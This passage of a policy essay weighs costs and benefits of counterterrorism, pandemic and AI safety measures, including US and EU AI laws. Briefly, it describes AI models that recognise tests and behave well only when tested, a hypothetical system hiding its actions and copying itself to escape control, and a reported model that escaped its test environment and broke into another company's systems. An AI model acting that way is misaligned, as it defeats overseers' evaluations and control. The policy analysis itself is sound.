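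Cheney's rule may have had a less direct effect, by making senior officials care less about the quality of the evidence. The WMD Commission found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. But the commission's co-chairman, Laurence Silberman, said it had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, according to The Vindicator. The commission's findings therefore support the view that bad analysis helped cause the war, but leave open whether Cheney's rule also contributed.

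### The price of preventing another hijacking

The best evidence on security spending comes from Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist. Their 2008 paper, *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, compared two ways to prevent another September 11. They divided each measure's annual cost by the lives it could be expected to save each year, which they calculated by multiplying the annual deaths expected without the new measures by the share of the risk that the measure removes.

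They assumed one attack like September 11 every ten years, or an average of about 300 deaths a year. This assumption favored the security measures, because hijackers had killed nobody in the United States in the years just before 2001.

To estimate each measure's share of the risk reduction, Stewart and Mueller assumed that all the new measures together would prevent every such attack. They credited half of the reduction to measures taken before boarding, such as intelligence and passenger screening, and divided the other half equally among hardened doors, resistance by passengers and crew, and air marshals, which gave each 16.67 percent. But marshals can only help on flights they take. The press estimated that marshals were on about 5 percent of flights, and Stewart and Mueller used 10 percent because marshals might choose riskier ones. This reduced the marshals' share to 1.67 percent.

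| Measure | Annual cost | Share of risk removed | Lives saved a year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened cockpit doors | 40 million dollars | 16.67 percent | 50 | 800,000 dollars |
| Air marshals | 900 million dollars | 1.67 percent | 5 | 180 million dollars |

US regulators usually accept costs of up to 1 to 10 million dollars per life saved. Cockpit doors fall well within that limit, but air marshals exceed it.

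These shares are the authors' judgments rather than measurements, but the conclusion holds even if they change substantially. If each life saved is valued at 10 million dollars, the doors are worth their cost if they remove more than 1.33 percent of the risk. The marshals would have to remove 30 percent, which is three times the share of flights the authors assume they cover.

The result depends more on the size of the attack. If the once-a-decade attack killed 30,000 people instead of 3,000, the marshals would cost $18 million per life saved. That figure would fall to $10 million at 54,000 deaths and $1.8 million at 300,000. A hijacked airliner is very unlikely to kill that many people, and marshals do little against other weapons. But a measure that looks wasteful against a familiar danger can be worthwhile if it would also prevent a much larger one.

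Counting only deaths also leaves out economic damage, which was enormous in 2001. *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) includes this damage and calculates how often attacks would have to occur for each security measure to break even. By then air marshals cost 1.2 billion dollars a year and, by the paper's estimate, removed about 1 percent of the risk on top of other defenses. If a successful attack cost 50 billion dollars, marshals would be worthwhile only if there would otherwise be at least 2.4 such attacks a year. At 200 billion dollars, an upper estimate of the total losses from September 11, the threshold would still be 0.6 attacks a year. By contrast, a light barrier that protects the cockpit while its door is open would cost 13.5 million dollars a year for the whole American fleet and would break even at one 50-billion-dollar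 attack every 200 years.

On these figures, marshals would fail a cost-benefit test even if officials treated one 50-billion-dollar attack a year as certain. They would prevent expected losses of half a billion dollars a year but cost more than twice that. Officials who left out cost, as Cheney did, might hire them anyway.

The government could have used the same method before 2001. Suppose officials in 2000 had valued each life at 10 million dollars and expected hardened doors to reduce the risk of a suicide hijacking by a sixth. If the attack would kill 3,000 people, the doors would break even at a probability of about 0.8 percent a year. If it would kill only 300, closer to what Clarke's note suggested, the break-even probability would be 8 percent. Underestimating the death toll could therefore lead officials to reject a worthwhile measure just as easily as underestimating the probability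 of an attack.

### Homeland security spending as a whole

Stewart and Mueller estimated in *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of United States Homeland Security Spending* (2008) that total annual federal spending on homeland security had risen by 32.1 billion dollars since 2001, after inflation. Terrorists killed 3,338 people in the United States between 1970 and 2001, an average of 104 a year. Nearly all died on September 11 or in the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995.

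| Assumption about the extra spending | Lives saved a year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| It halves the historical death rate | 52 | 617 million dollars |
| It eliminates terrorist deaths | 104 | 309 million dollars |
| It prevents one attack like September 11 every six years | 500 | 64 million dollars |

Some of the spending may also have caused deaths. Slower and more expensive airport security leads some people to drive instead of taking short flights, and driving is far more dangerous. Stewart and Mueller cite an estimate of up to 516 extra road deaths a year. If that is right, these deaths could offset even the most generous estimate of the lives saved.

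Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, repeated the exercise with a wider measure of spending that included intelligence and state and local governments. By 2009 the increase had reached 75 billion dollars a year. They assumed that it removed 45 percent of the risk. For the increase to break even, there would have to be 1,667 attacks a year like the attempted Times Square bombing of 2010, more than four a day, and the added spending would have to prevent nearly half of them.

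That number depends on the choice of a fairly small attack, with an implied loss of about 100 million dollars. If each attack instead did 200 billion dollars of damage, the spending would break even at about one attack every 14 months. For a nuclear explosion that cost 5 trillion dollars, it would break even at one every 30 years, or a probability of about 3.3 percent a year.

### What these estimates may miss

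The nuclear case is the most serious challenge to Mueller and Stewart's conclusion, because an average of past deaths includes no nuclear attack. They deliberately left weapons of mass destruction out of their 2008 study of homeland security. They answer that guards, barriers and airport searches would do little against a nuclear weapon, and that a government worried about one should track nuclear material abroad and run sting operations against smugglers. This is a good answer for most of the spending, but a weaker one for spending on intelligence, which might uncover a nuclear plot as well as a car bomb.

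Attacks may also have been rare because the measures worked. Mueller and Stewart find this hard to believe, since terrorism in the United States was rare before the spending too. In their 2008 study, they estimated that the plots American authorities claimed to have foiled since 2001 would have killed about 1,500 people. Passengers and crew, not the security services, had stopped one of these plots, the attempted shoe bombing of an airliner. Britain, Canada and Australia also spent less than half as much in proportion to their size. This comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because al-Qaeda was especially determined to attack the United States.

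Deterrence is even harder to measure. Air marshals made dozens of arrests after 2001, none of them related to terrorism, but attacks that marshals deter produce no arrests. Because hijackers don't know which flights carry marshals, marshals could also deter attacks on flights they aren't on. But to justify the cost given in the 2008 study, they would have to prevent 30 percent of attacks, and people who are willing to die may accept a one-in-ten chance of meeting a marshal.

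Attackers can also switch targets. If better airport security leads a group to bomb a train instead, the security has saved fewer lives than a count of prevented hijackings suggests. Stewart and Mueller reply that many terrorists plan badly and adapt slowly, and that their choice of targets often looks almost random. This makes systematic switching less likely, but they had no measure of how often attackers switch.

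### Blame for attacks and blame for waste

Officials had little to gain by cutting security measures that failed a cost-benefit test. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist James Fallows, who pointed out that a politician who supports more security can never be "proven 'wrong'". If no attack follows, the measures seem to have worked, and if one does, the country seems to need more of them. A politician who cuts security is blamed for any later attack and gets no credit if none occurs. Israeli intelligence officers faced similar incentives after the Yom Kippur War.

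Officials also lacked good figures to defend a cut. A National Academy of Sciences committee spent almost two years examining risk analysis at the Department of Homeland Security. In its 2010 report, the committee found no methods adequate to support the department's decisions on terrorism, although the department's natural disaster models were close to the best available.

Politicians may nevertheless overestimate the political risk of doing less. Passengers accepted the changes when officials allowed short scissors back on planes, froze the hiring of air marshals and let trusted travelers keep their shoes on. In 2007 New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, told people worried about terrorism to "get a life", and voters reelected him two years later. But an attempt in 2013 to allow more knives on planes failed. No major attack followed any of these relaxations, so they do not show how the public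 would treat an official who relaxed a rule shortly before a disaster.

Before September 2001, officials could neglect terrorism with little political risk. The 9/11 Commission found no major national survey from 2000 or the first eight months of 2001 that asked a question about it. Officials' fear of being blamed for missing a threat grew strong only after they had missed one, much as the agencies' surprise in 1991 contributed to their false alarm about Iraq.

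Officials overreacted when they treated the possibility of a disaster as reason enough to act, without asking how much a measure would cost or how much of the danger it would remove. A low threshold for action did not by itself cause the waste, since hardened cockpit doors also guarded against an improbable attack and were well worth their cost. But a low threshold makes the officials' mistake easier, because when almost any threat qualifies, only a comparison of costs and effects can rule a measure out.

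### From terrorism to AI

The same comparison works for AI. In the invented example, at a probability of 1 percent, compulsory testing saves 34,000 lives on average at about 59,000 dollars each, which is even less than the cost per life saved by the cockpit doors. The halt to frontier development saves 170,000 lives at about 17.6 million dollars each, which is above the usual limit but far below the figure for the air marshals. Judging the two as a single AI safety budget would hide this difference, just as the total for homeland security hides the value of the doors.

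Governments facing AI are also in a position more like that of 2000 than 2002, since no AI catastrophe has happened. Public concern alone may not make them act. In a 1998 poll, 84 percent of Americans called international terrorism a critical threat, yet the government still left cockpit doors weak. After a first disaster, governments could quickly come under pressure to act, and one without worked-out options might adopt whichever drastic measure someone had ready. It would do better to estimate the costs and effects of several measures beforehand.

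The blame asymmetry may be weaker for AI, however. The burden of airport security is spread over millions of taxpayers and travelers, who have little reason to organize against it. A halt to AI development would hurt a few rich companies badly, and they would campaign against it and hold officials responsible for lost jobs and a Chinese lead in AI. Officials could then face as much blame for acting as for waiting.

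The mistake over the aluminum tubes could recur in AI testing. Some models can recognize tests, so a good result may mean that a model is safe or that it behaved well only because it recognized the test. If evaluators treat every bad result as proof of danger and every good one as proof of deception, they will repeat the analysts' error. They can reduce this risk by deciding before a test which results would make them less worried, and by using methods that are hard for a model to fool.

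Mueller and Stewart's reliance on past deaths does not carry over to AI. They ask people who expect far worse terrorism to explain why terrorists should suddenly become much more capable, which is fair because decades of attacks show no such trend. But AI systems become more capable every few months, and there are no recorded deaths from loss of control, so an average of past cases gives a government almost no guidance. AI could also make the terrorism figures outdated. Mueller and Stewart describe most terrorists caught in the United States since 2001 as incompetent, and al-Qaeda's plan in 2001 depended on finding a few men who could learn to fly large jets. An AI system that taught the missing skills would weaken one of the main reasons attacks have been rare.

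Some AI scenarios also have no human adversary. If a flaw makes many AI agents fail together, no attacker is looking for the weakest defense or switching targets when engineers strengthen one, as a person using a chatbot to plan an attack on the power grid could. Engineers can therefore estimate the benefit of a repair more reliably, though they cannot count on deterrence. Loss of control is a harder case, because a system that hid its actions and copied itself elsewhere might work around defenses as a terrorist does, even if nobody intended any harm. Threats of punishment might not deter it, and governments could not count on it to make the clumsy mistakes that have helped them catch many terrorists.

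## What the biosecurity record shows

Governments have also made both errors with dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and in 2003 it began vaccinating health workers against a smallpox attack that never came either. When a pandemic did arrive in 2020, governments were short of masks, tests and plans despite years of warnings.

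### The swine flu program of 1976

In January 1976, many Army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections. One refused to go to the hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had swine flu. Experts believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Investigators eventually counted 13 cases and found signs that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus from one another, but they found no such spread outside Fort Dix.

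*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of a later health secretary, reconstructs what happened next from files and interviews. On March 10 the CDC's outside advisers agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most privately put the chance between 2 and 20 percent, but none shared their estimates at the meeting, because they regarded them as personal judgments, not science.

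Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, finished a memorandum that would reach President Gerald Ford. Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu but gave no probability. He recommended vaccinating the whole population of 213 million within three months, at a cost of $134 million. The health secretary, David Mathews, asked what the probability was, and an official told him it was unknown. Mathews took this to mean it was above zero, which he thought was enough for action if there was time. He reasoned that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the chance had been "just two or five percent".

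This is close to the reasoning Dick Cheney used 25 years later. Cheney was Ford's chief of staff in 1976 and attended a meeting on the program, though nothing shows that he got the idea there.

The estimate also grew as officials passed it up the government. Mathews wrote to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". The advisers had not said that the virus would spread, or that it would be as deadly as in 1918 if it did. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that these are separate chances. If each is 2 percent, the chance of both is 1 in 2,500.

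One adviser, Russell Alexander, wanted to make the vaccine and stockpile it. He asked what evidence about the disease would lead the government to do that instead of using the vaccine right away, and nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already dismissed the idea. A flu shot takes two weeks to protect someone, while the virus makes people ill within days, so the staff feared that air travelers would spread the virus across the country before a vaccination campaign could catch up. Another official worried about how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in refrigerators.

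Only the manufacturing decision was urgent. Drug companies grow flu vaccine in eggs, and they had to know within about two weeks whether to order more. Sencer presented this decision and the decision to vaccinate everyone as a single choice, "go or no go". Ford announced the program on March 24, and Congress soon approved $135 million for it.

Vaccinations began on October 1, after a long delay because insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits. In November, doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal paralysis, in people who had received the shot. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* (Maro, Fryback and colleagues, 2014) reports that early data suggested the condition was about seven times as common among vaccinated people. The government suspended the program on December 16 and never resumed mass vaccination. Neustadt and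 Fineberg put the risk at about one death for every two million people vaccinated, or roughly 20 deaths in all. Other accounts give about 30.

### Was it an overreaction?

Neustadt and Fineberg blame experts who were too confident in theories based on very few pandemics. Kilbourne, one of the country's leading flu specialists, had noticed that pandemics began in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and expected another about 11 years after the last. Neustadt and Fineberg also fault officials for deciding more than they had to in March and for never saying what evidence would change their minds. They think the government should have ordered the vaccine and tied its use to a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Leading skeptics told them that the vaccinations could have been planned and carried out within two months of such an outbreak.

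Fineberg later told the Bulletin of the World Health Organization, in *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), that words such as "possible" were part of the problem. An event is "possible" whether its chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in a million. If the probability falls from the first to the second, the policy should change, but an official told only that the event is "possible" won't notice the drop.

In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defend the program they ran. They argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact, and that the program cost less than $500 million in 2005 dollars, a tiny fraction of the cost of a pandemic. The 1918 virus had also seemed to fade after a spring outbreak at an army base, and spread widely only in late summer. They concede that the decision to begin vaccinating because of the Fort Dix outbreak alone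 is open to serious debate. Their claim that the CDC deliberately played down 1918 is less convincing, since Sencer's memorandum listed that pandemic's death toll among its opening facts.

The main argument for the program is better than its reputation suggests. Suppose a moderate pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans, and vaccination would have saved half of them. Even if the probability of that pandemic was only 2 percent, the lowest of the advisers' private guesses, the program would have saved 500 lives on average, at about $1 million each. US regulators usually accept costs well above that for each life saved.

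But this compares the program with doing nothing, whereas Alexander had proposed holding the vaccine until a second outbreak. Suppose that waiting would have saved 15,000 of those 25,000 people. Compared with vaccinating at once, it would then have led to 10,000 more deaths if the pandemic came, and about 20 fewer deaths from side effects if it did not. On these invented figures, vaccinating at once was better if the chance of a pandemic was above 0.2 percent.

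Sencer's choice was therefore defensible in March, when his advisers' guesses were at least ten times that high. By October the virus had not spread for eight months, and the chance may well have fallen below 0.2 percent. Nobody had written down a probability in March, so there was none to revise. As long as Ford heard that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown, he had no reason to change course.

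The calculation leaves out the damage to the CDC's credibility, which Neustadt and Fineberg thought was large. Reporters had regarded the CDC as one of the last federal agencies above suspicion, and after 1976 they no longer did. Fewer people might believe a later warning from the agency, even if it was correct.

### The smallpox program of 2002 and 2003

Smallpox kills about 30 percent of the people who catch it. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep the virus. After the 2001 attacks, American officials feared that terrorists or a hostile state might have it too. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a vaccination program, but said the government had "no information that a smallpox release is imminent".

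The CDC planned to vaccinate 500,000 volunteer health workers against smallpox in 30 days, then up to 10 million more health and emergency workers, and later members of the public who insisted on it. GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), an audit for Congress, reported 31,297 vaccinations by the tenth week, about 6 percent of the first target. By then the CDC had said that as few as 50,000 vaccinated workers might be enough.

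In late March three recently vaccinated people died of heart attacks. Later research found no more heart attacks than chance would explain, but doctors had also begun to see cases of heart inflammation, which the vaccine probably did cause. According to the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), vaccinations fell from between 3,000 and 5,000 a week to a few hundred by the end of April. In August 2004, five people received the vaccine.

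Fewer than 40,000 people had received the smallpox vaccine under the program by the end of 2004. The Institute of Medicine concluded that the government had never fully explained to health workers why it chose smallpox, why it wanted to vaccinate before an attack, or why this was urgent. The CDC's advisers had first recommended vaccinating up to 20,000 people. They later accepted 500,000 after a rough calculation of 100 workers at each of about 5,100 hospitals. Their chairman said the committee had heard that the risk was "low but not zero" and could not put a number on it.

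A number would have made a great difference. In January 2003, Bozzette, Boer and colleagues (2003), in *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy*, estimated how many people would die in various scenarios if officials waited for an outbreak, then isolated patients and vaccinated their contacts:

| Scenario | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Release from a laboratory | 7 |
| Infected people deliberately spread the virus | 19 |
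| Attack on a building | 300 |
| Low-impact attack on an airport | 2,735 |
| High-impact attack on an airport | 54,729 |

Vaccinating health workers in advance would kill about 25 people. Bozzette and colleagues calculated that it would save lives on balance if the probability was above 22 percent for a building attack or 0.2 percent for a high-impact airport attack. Vaccinating the public as well would raise vaccine deaths to 482 and be worthwhile only if a very large attack was much more likely.

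These are break-even probabilities measured in lives instead of dollars. They imply that advance vaccination of health workers would save about 114 people in a building attack and about 12,500 in the worst airport attack. If either attack had a 1 percent chance of happening, vaccination would kill 25 people and save an average of about 125 in the airport case but only about one in the building case. A government that followed the one percent doctrine would order the vaccinations in both cases, because it would treat the building attack as certain and count all 114 lives as saved.

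The argument continued despite the model. In an interview for Relias Media's *RAND study*, Bozzette said that health professionals found the president's plan too aggressive and defense analysts found it not aggressive enough. Few critics disputed the model. They may have disagreed mainly about the probability of an attack, the one number the model could not provide.

Volunteers had good reason to hesitate. *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination* (2003) considers a 1 in 10 chance of an attack that causes 1,000 initial cases. In a country of 280 million, an average person would have about a 1 in 2.8 million chance of being one of those cases. Bozzette's figures imply about one death for every 360,000 health workers vaccinated. Health workers would face more danger than the average person in an outbreak, but the government was asking them to accept a known risk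 and would not describe the benefit.

The program also increased other risks. In a March 2003 survey, 79 percent of local health agencies reported that smallpox work had harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism. Some delayed childhood vaccinations, and one county struggled to handle a tuberculosis outbreak at the same time.

One university hospital system planned how to vaccinate its staff against smallpox but decided to begin only if a case appeared anywhere in the world, the government reported a serious risk, or someone found the virus outside the two official laboratories. Waiting was the better choice because the smallpox vaccine, unlike a flu shot, usually prevents or weakens the disease even when given up to three days after exposure.

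### Neglect before Covid-19

Officials had far better evidence about pandemics than anyone has about AI catastrophe. Britain's 2015 National Risk Register put the chance of an influenza pandemic within five years at between 1 in 20 and 1 in 2. In *The Neglected Dimension of Global Security* (2016), an international commission estimated that pandemics cost the world more than 60 billion dollars a year on average, and asked for 4.5 billion a year to prepare. That spending would have paid for itself by preventing 7.5 percent of the losses. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the WHO and the World Bank had set up, warned that a respiratory pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people.

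Despite the warnings, the main federal grant for emergency preparedness in American state health departments fell from about $940 million in 2002 to about $675 million in 2020, without adjusting for inflation. The government handed out about 85 million protective masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and never replaced most of them. In 2019, a few months before Covid-19 arrived, federal and state officials rehearsed their response to a simulated flu pandemic that killed 586,000 Americans, and found confusion over who was in charge and shortages of equipment.

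The pandemic exposed the same gaps. Hospitals ran short of masks and gowns, and the CDC's first test kits were faulty, so American officials could not tell how far the virus had spread in February 2020. In March, Britain stopped testing most people with symptoms outside hospitals because it could not process enough tests. More than a million Americans have died of Covid-19. By Jones's estimate, the United States gave up 4 percent of GDP, more than a thousand times its previous annual spending on the state grants.

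Official reviews found failures of planning as well as funding. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up, concluded in 2021 that too many governments had spent February 2020 waiting to see what would happen instead of acting to contain the virus. In July 2024 the first report of Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Britain's strategy, which dated from 2011, dealt with influenza. It concentrated on coping with deaths and included too little on preventing the spread. An official risk assessment had assumed that an outbreak of a new infectious disease other than flu might kill up to 100 people.

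British officials had assigned a sizeable probability to the pandemic they expected. Stating a probability helps a government revise its policy, but it does not ensure that anyone pays for masks. The estimate also covered only influenza, an example of the problem Dominitz and Manski raise of an analyst's list of possible situations being too short.

### Budgets and pathogen research since 2025

The United States reduced several kinds of preparation after the pandemic. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the country to leave the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In August 2025 the health department canceled 22 projects worth nearly $500 million to develop mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can design unusually quickly for a new virus. More recently, the Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that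 the administration is reviving biosecurity work after earlier cuts because AI might enable biological attacks.

The government has also restricted research that might start a pandemic. Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily, and some people suspect that research of this kind led to Covid-19. Others think the evidence points to animals. In 2025 Trump ordered agencies to pause or review such projects, and in July 2026 the White House published a permanent policy. An account on the Chinese site Huxiu, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), gives its main terms:

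- The rules appear to apply to all pathogens, not only to those that could cause a pandemic.
- The government will not fund seven kinds of research, including work that could make a pathogen more transmissible, the revival of extinct pathogens, and the creation of "mirror life" (microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules).
- An independent committee will review doubtful projects, which funding agencies used to review themselves.
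- Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal money and their eligibility for new life science grants for up to five years.

The White House gave agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance. Meanwhile, 40 projects that the agencies had paused in 2025 remained on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment, so fear of sudden catastrophe is a poor reason to stop those projects.

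Even some scientists who want tighter rules dislike the vague wording, as SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter control, said that the policy could turn out to be either too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Infectious disease experts also warn that the limits could leave the country less ready for the next outbreak, according to Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*

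Both sides can claim to be cautious, as Sunstein would expect, because the same experiment might help scientists prepare for a pandemic or cause one. A flat ban is easiest to defend for mirror life, which could in theory threaten all life on Earth. It is harder to defend for a broad category, such as work that might help a pathogen evade the immune system, because the danger and benefit vary greatly between projects. The policy covers only federally funded research, and Congress would have to pass a law to reach private laboratories.

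### What separated overreaction from neglect

| Case | Stated probability | Cost | Reversibility | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu program, 1976 | "Strong possibility"; private guesses of 2 to 20 percent | 135 million dollars and about 20 to 30 deaths | Officials could stop the program but not undo the injections | No pandemic; the CDC lost credibility |
| Smallpox program, 2002 to 2003 | "Low but not zero" | Disrupted health services; a predicted 25 deaths if nearly all health workers took part | Officials could stop the program but not undo the injections | No attack; fewer than 40,000 vaccinated |
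| Pandemic preparedness before 2020 | In Britain, 1 in 20 to 1 in 2 within five years, for influenza | 4.5 billion dollars a year requested worldwide | Governments could raise spending at any time, but not quickly enough once the virus spread | Pandemic with severe shortages |
| Pathogen research rules, 2025 to 2026 | None | Lost research | Agencies can restore funding, but not the lost time | Not yet known |

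These few cases can show whether an explanation fails, but they cannot prove a general rule. Three of them are mainly American, and people remember them because they went badly. A precaution that quietly prevented an outbreak would probably not be on the list.

One explanation is that governments overreact when a recent disaster is on their minds and neglect threats when none is. The smallpox program fits this well, since it followed the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001. The swine flu program fits less well, because the pandemic that frightened officials had happened 58 years earlier. But several of them had grown up hearing family stories about it. Theodore Cooper, the government's top health official under Mathews, had heard from his father, a physician, how people died in 1918. A vivid memory may therefore matter more than a recent one.

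A shock can also lead to good preparation. After a deadly outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015, South Korea changed its law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. In early 2020 it tested far more widely than most countries. Hardened cockpit doors also came after a shock and were worth their cost. A recent disaster seems to make governments willing to spend without ensuring that they spend well.

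The other explanation is that officials overreact when they treat preparing for a threat and acting on it as a single decision. This fits 1976 closely, because only making the vaccine was urgent, not injecting it. It also fits the smallpox program, at least for the millions of police officers, firefighters and other workers whom the government wanted to vaccinate in advance. The neglect before 2020, by contrast, was a failure to prepare. Separating the two decisions would have prevented much of the overreaction. It would also have made preparation easier to support, since storing masks did not require believing that a pandemic was coming.

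Preparing and acting are not always easy to tell apart. Somebody must be able to treat the first smallpox patients safely, so vaccinating a small team in advance counts as preparation even though it exposes people to the vaccine. This makes the advisers' original figure of 20,000 easier to justify than the later 10 million. Preparation can also target the wrong danger, as Britain's did, and it can be dangerous itself, which is why governments restrict research on pathogens.

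Holding back is also risky. If swine flu had spread as fast as Sencer's staff feared, stockpiling vaccine would have saved fewer people than vaccinating early. Smallpox planners knew that vaccination within three days of exposure usually still works, but flu planners had to guess whether a late campaign could catch up with the virus.

For AI, compulsory testing and a legal power to halt development are preparation, and the halt itself is the action. These preparations are harder to keep ready than vaccines were. Masks and vaccines last for years, yet governments let their stocks run down once memories of the last outbreak had faded. Tests of AI models and lists of who owns the largest computing clusters can become outdated within months, so if a government pays for them only after a scare, they may be useless by the next one.

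## The rules governments have applied to AI

Governments have not said how likely an AI catastrophe must be before they will restrict developers. Observers have to infer the rules from how much evidence governments asked for, whom they made bear the burden, and whether they could reverse a measure that proved to be a mistake.

### California and New York

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to AI models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train (Brice, 2024, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Developers would have had to run safety tests on these models. They would also have had to send their safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to turn off the models they controlled, and they would have faced liability if one caused harm (Los Angeles Times, 2024, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety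 bill opposed by Silicon Valley*).

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it focused on large and expensive models, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. He wrote that any California rule had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

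Newsom's objection about small models is weak. If they may be dangerous too, the remedy is a wider bill, and he offered no better evidence about small models than the legislature had about large ones. His complaint about basic functions is an ordinary argument about cost and holds up better, though he gave no estimate. Although he rejected waiting, in practice he came closest to the view that unfounded probabilities should not justify restrictions. Brice describes an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry to defeat the bill, as one would expect when a few rich companies bear the burden.

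A year after the veto, Newsom signed a successor bill, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, as OpenAI's Chris Lehane notes in *AI raises the stakes for national security* (2026). The statute, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things. The law firm Goodwin (2025) summarizes these as helping to create or release weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control. A model that escapes its developer's control without hurting anyone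 or destroying anything therefore has not caused a catastrophe under the law.

The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage these risks and, according to the bill summary on CalMatters, send the state's emergency office summaries of their risk assessments. These are process rules in Casper's sense, and no official has to state a probability before they apply. They follow the weak form of the precautionary principle and resemble measure A in the invented example.

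The smallest event that meets the definition would not justify even a modest law. Suppose complying with SB 53 cost developers 100 million dollars a year and reduced the danger by a tenth. The law would break even against an event causing 1 billion dollars of damage only if that event were certain to happen every year. It would break even against the 340 trillion dollar catastrophe in the invented example at an annual probability of about 1 in 340,000. The case for SB 53 therefore depends on much larger disasters than its definition requires, or on the value of the information it produces.

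Newsom's complaint about judging models by their size also applies to SB 53. If a model needed slightly more than 10²⁶ operations to train when the law took effect, a developer could match it a year later with about a third as many, even at the slowest rate of progress in algorithms that Barnett cites. The new model would fall below the law's threshold.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it required developers that spent at least 100 million dollars on training to publish a safety protocol and implement "appropriate" safeguards. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or 1 billion dollars in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that this harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Courts tend to use such phrases after a harm, to decide whether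 someone's conduct led to it. If the phrase instead meant that the harm had to be more likely than not, a 1 percent danger would not qualify. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

### The European Union

The European Union requires less evidence than California before it acts. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but bears the burden of proof. It must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act scheduled the European Commission's power to fine developers to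 begin a year later. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, but not the duties for the largest models.

This is more precautionary than anything in California, though a developer does not have to prove its model safe before releasing it. The Act is weaker once something goes wrong. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Williams (2026), in *We Are Catastrophically Underreacting to Artificial Intelligence*, no human directed it. The Act might not require developers to report such a break-in. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the only relevant category is serious harm to property, which seems to cover only physical objects, and the break-in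 damaged none. The Commission has recognized the problem and found a workaround for cybersecurity breaches.

Near misses are the evidence a government most needs about events that have never happened, and a reporting duty that begins with physical damage would leave out most of them.

### Federal policy in public and in private

In public, the Trump administration has treated AI catastrophe as too uncertain to justify restrictions. It revoked President Biden's AI order in January 2025. The AI Safety Institute, which Newsom had cited as a source of evidence, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where companies voluntarily submit models for testing. According to The Progressive (2026), the administration's policy framework of March 20, 2026 calls for "accelerating deployment of AI applications across sectors" and for overriding state AI laws. The administration also proposed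 cutting the budget of CAISI's parent agency by more than 40 percent.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Some proposals to override state AI laws would spare "generally applicable" ones. SB 53 would probably not qualify, because it places new requirements specifically on AI companies, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*. Overriding it without a federal replacement would rely on the danger being small, and the states' residents would bear the harm if it were not.

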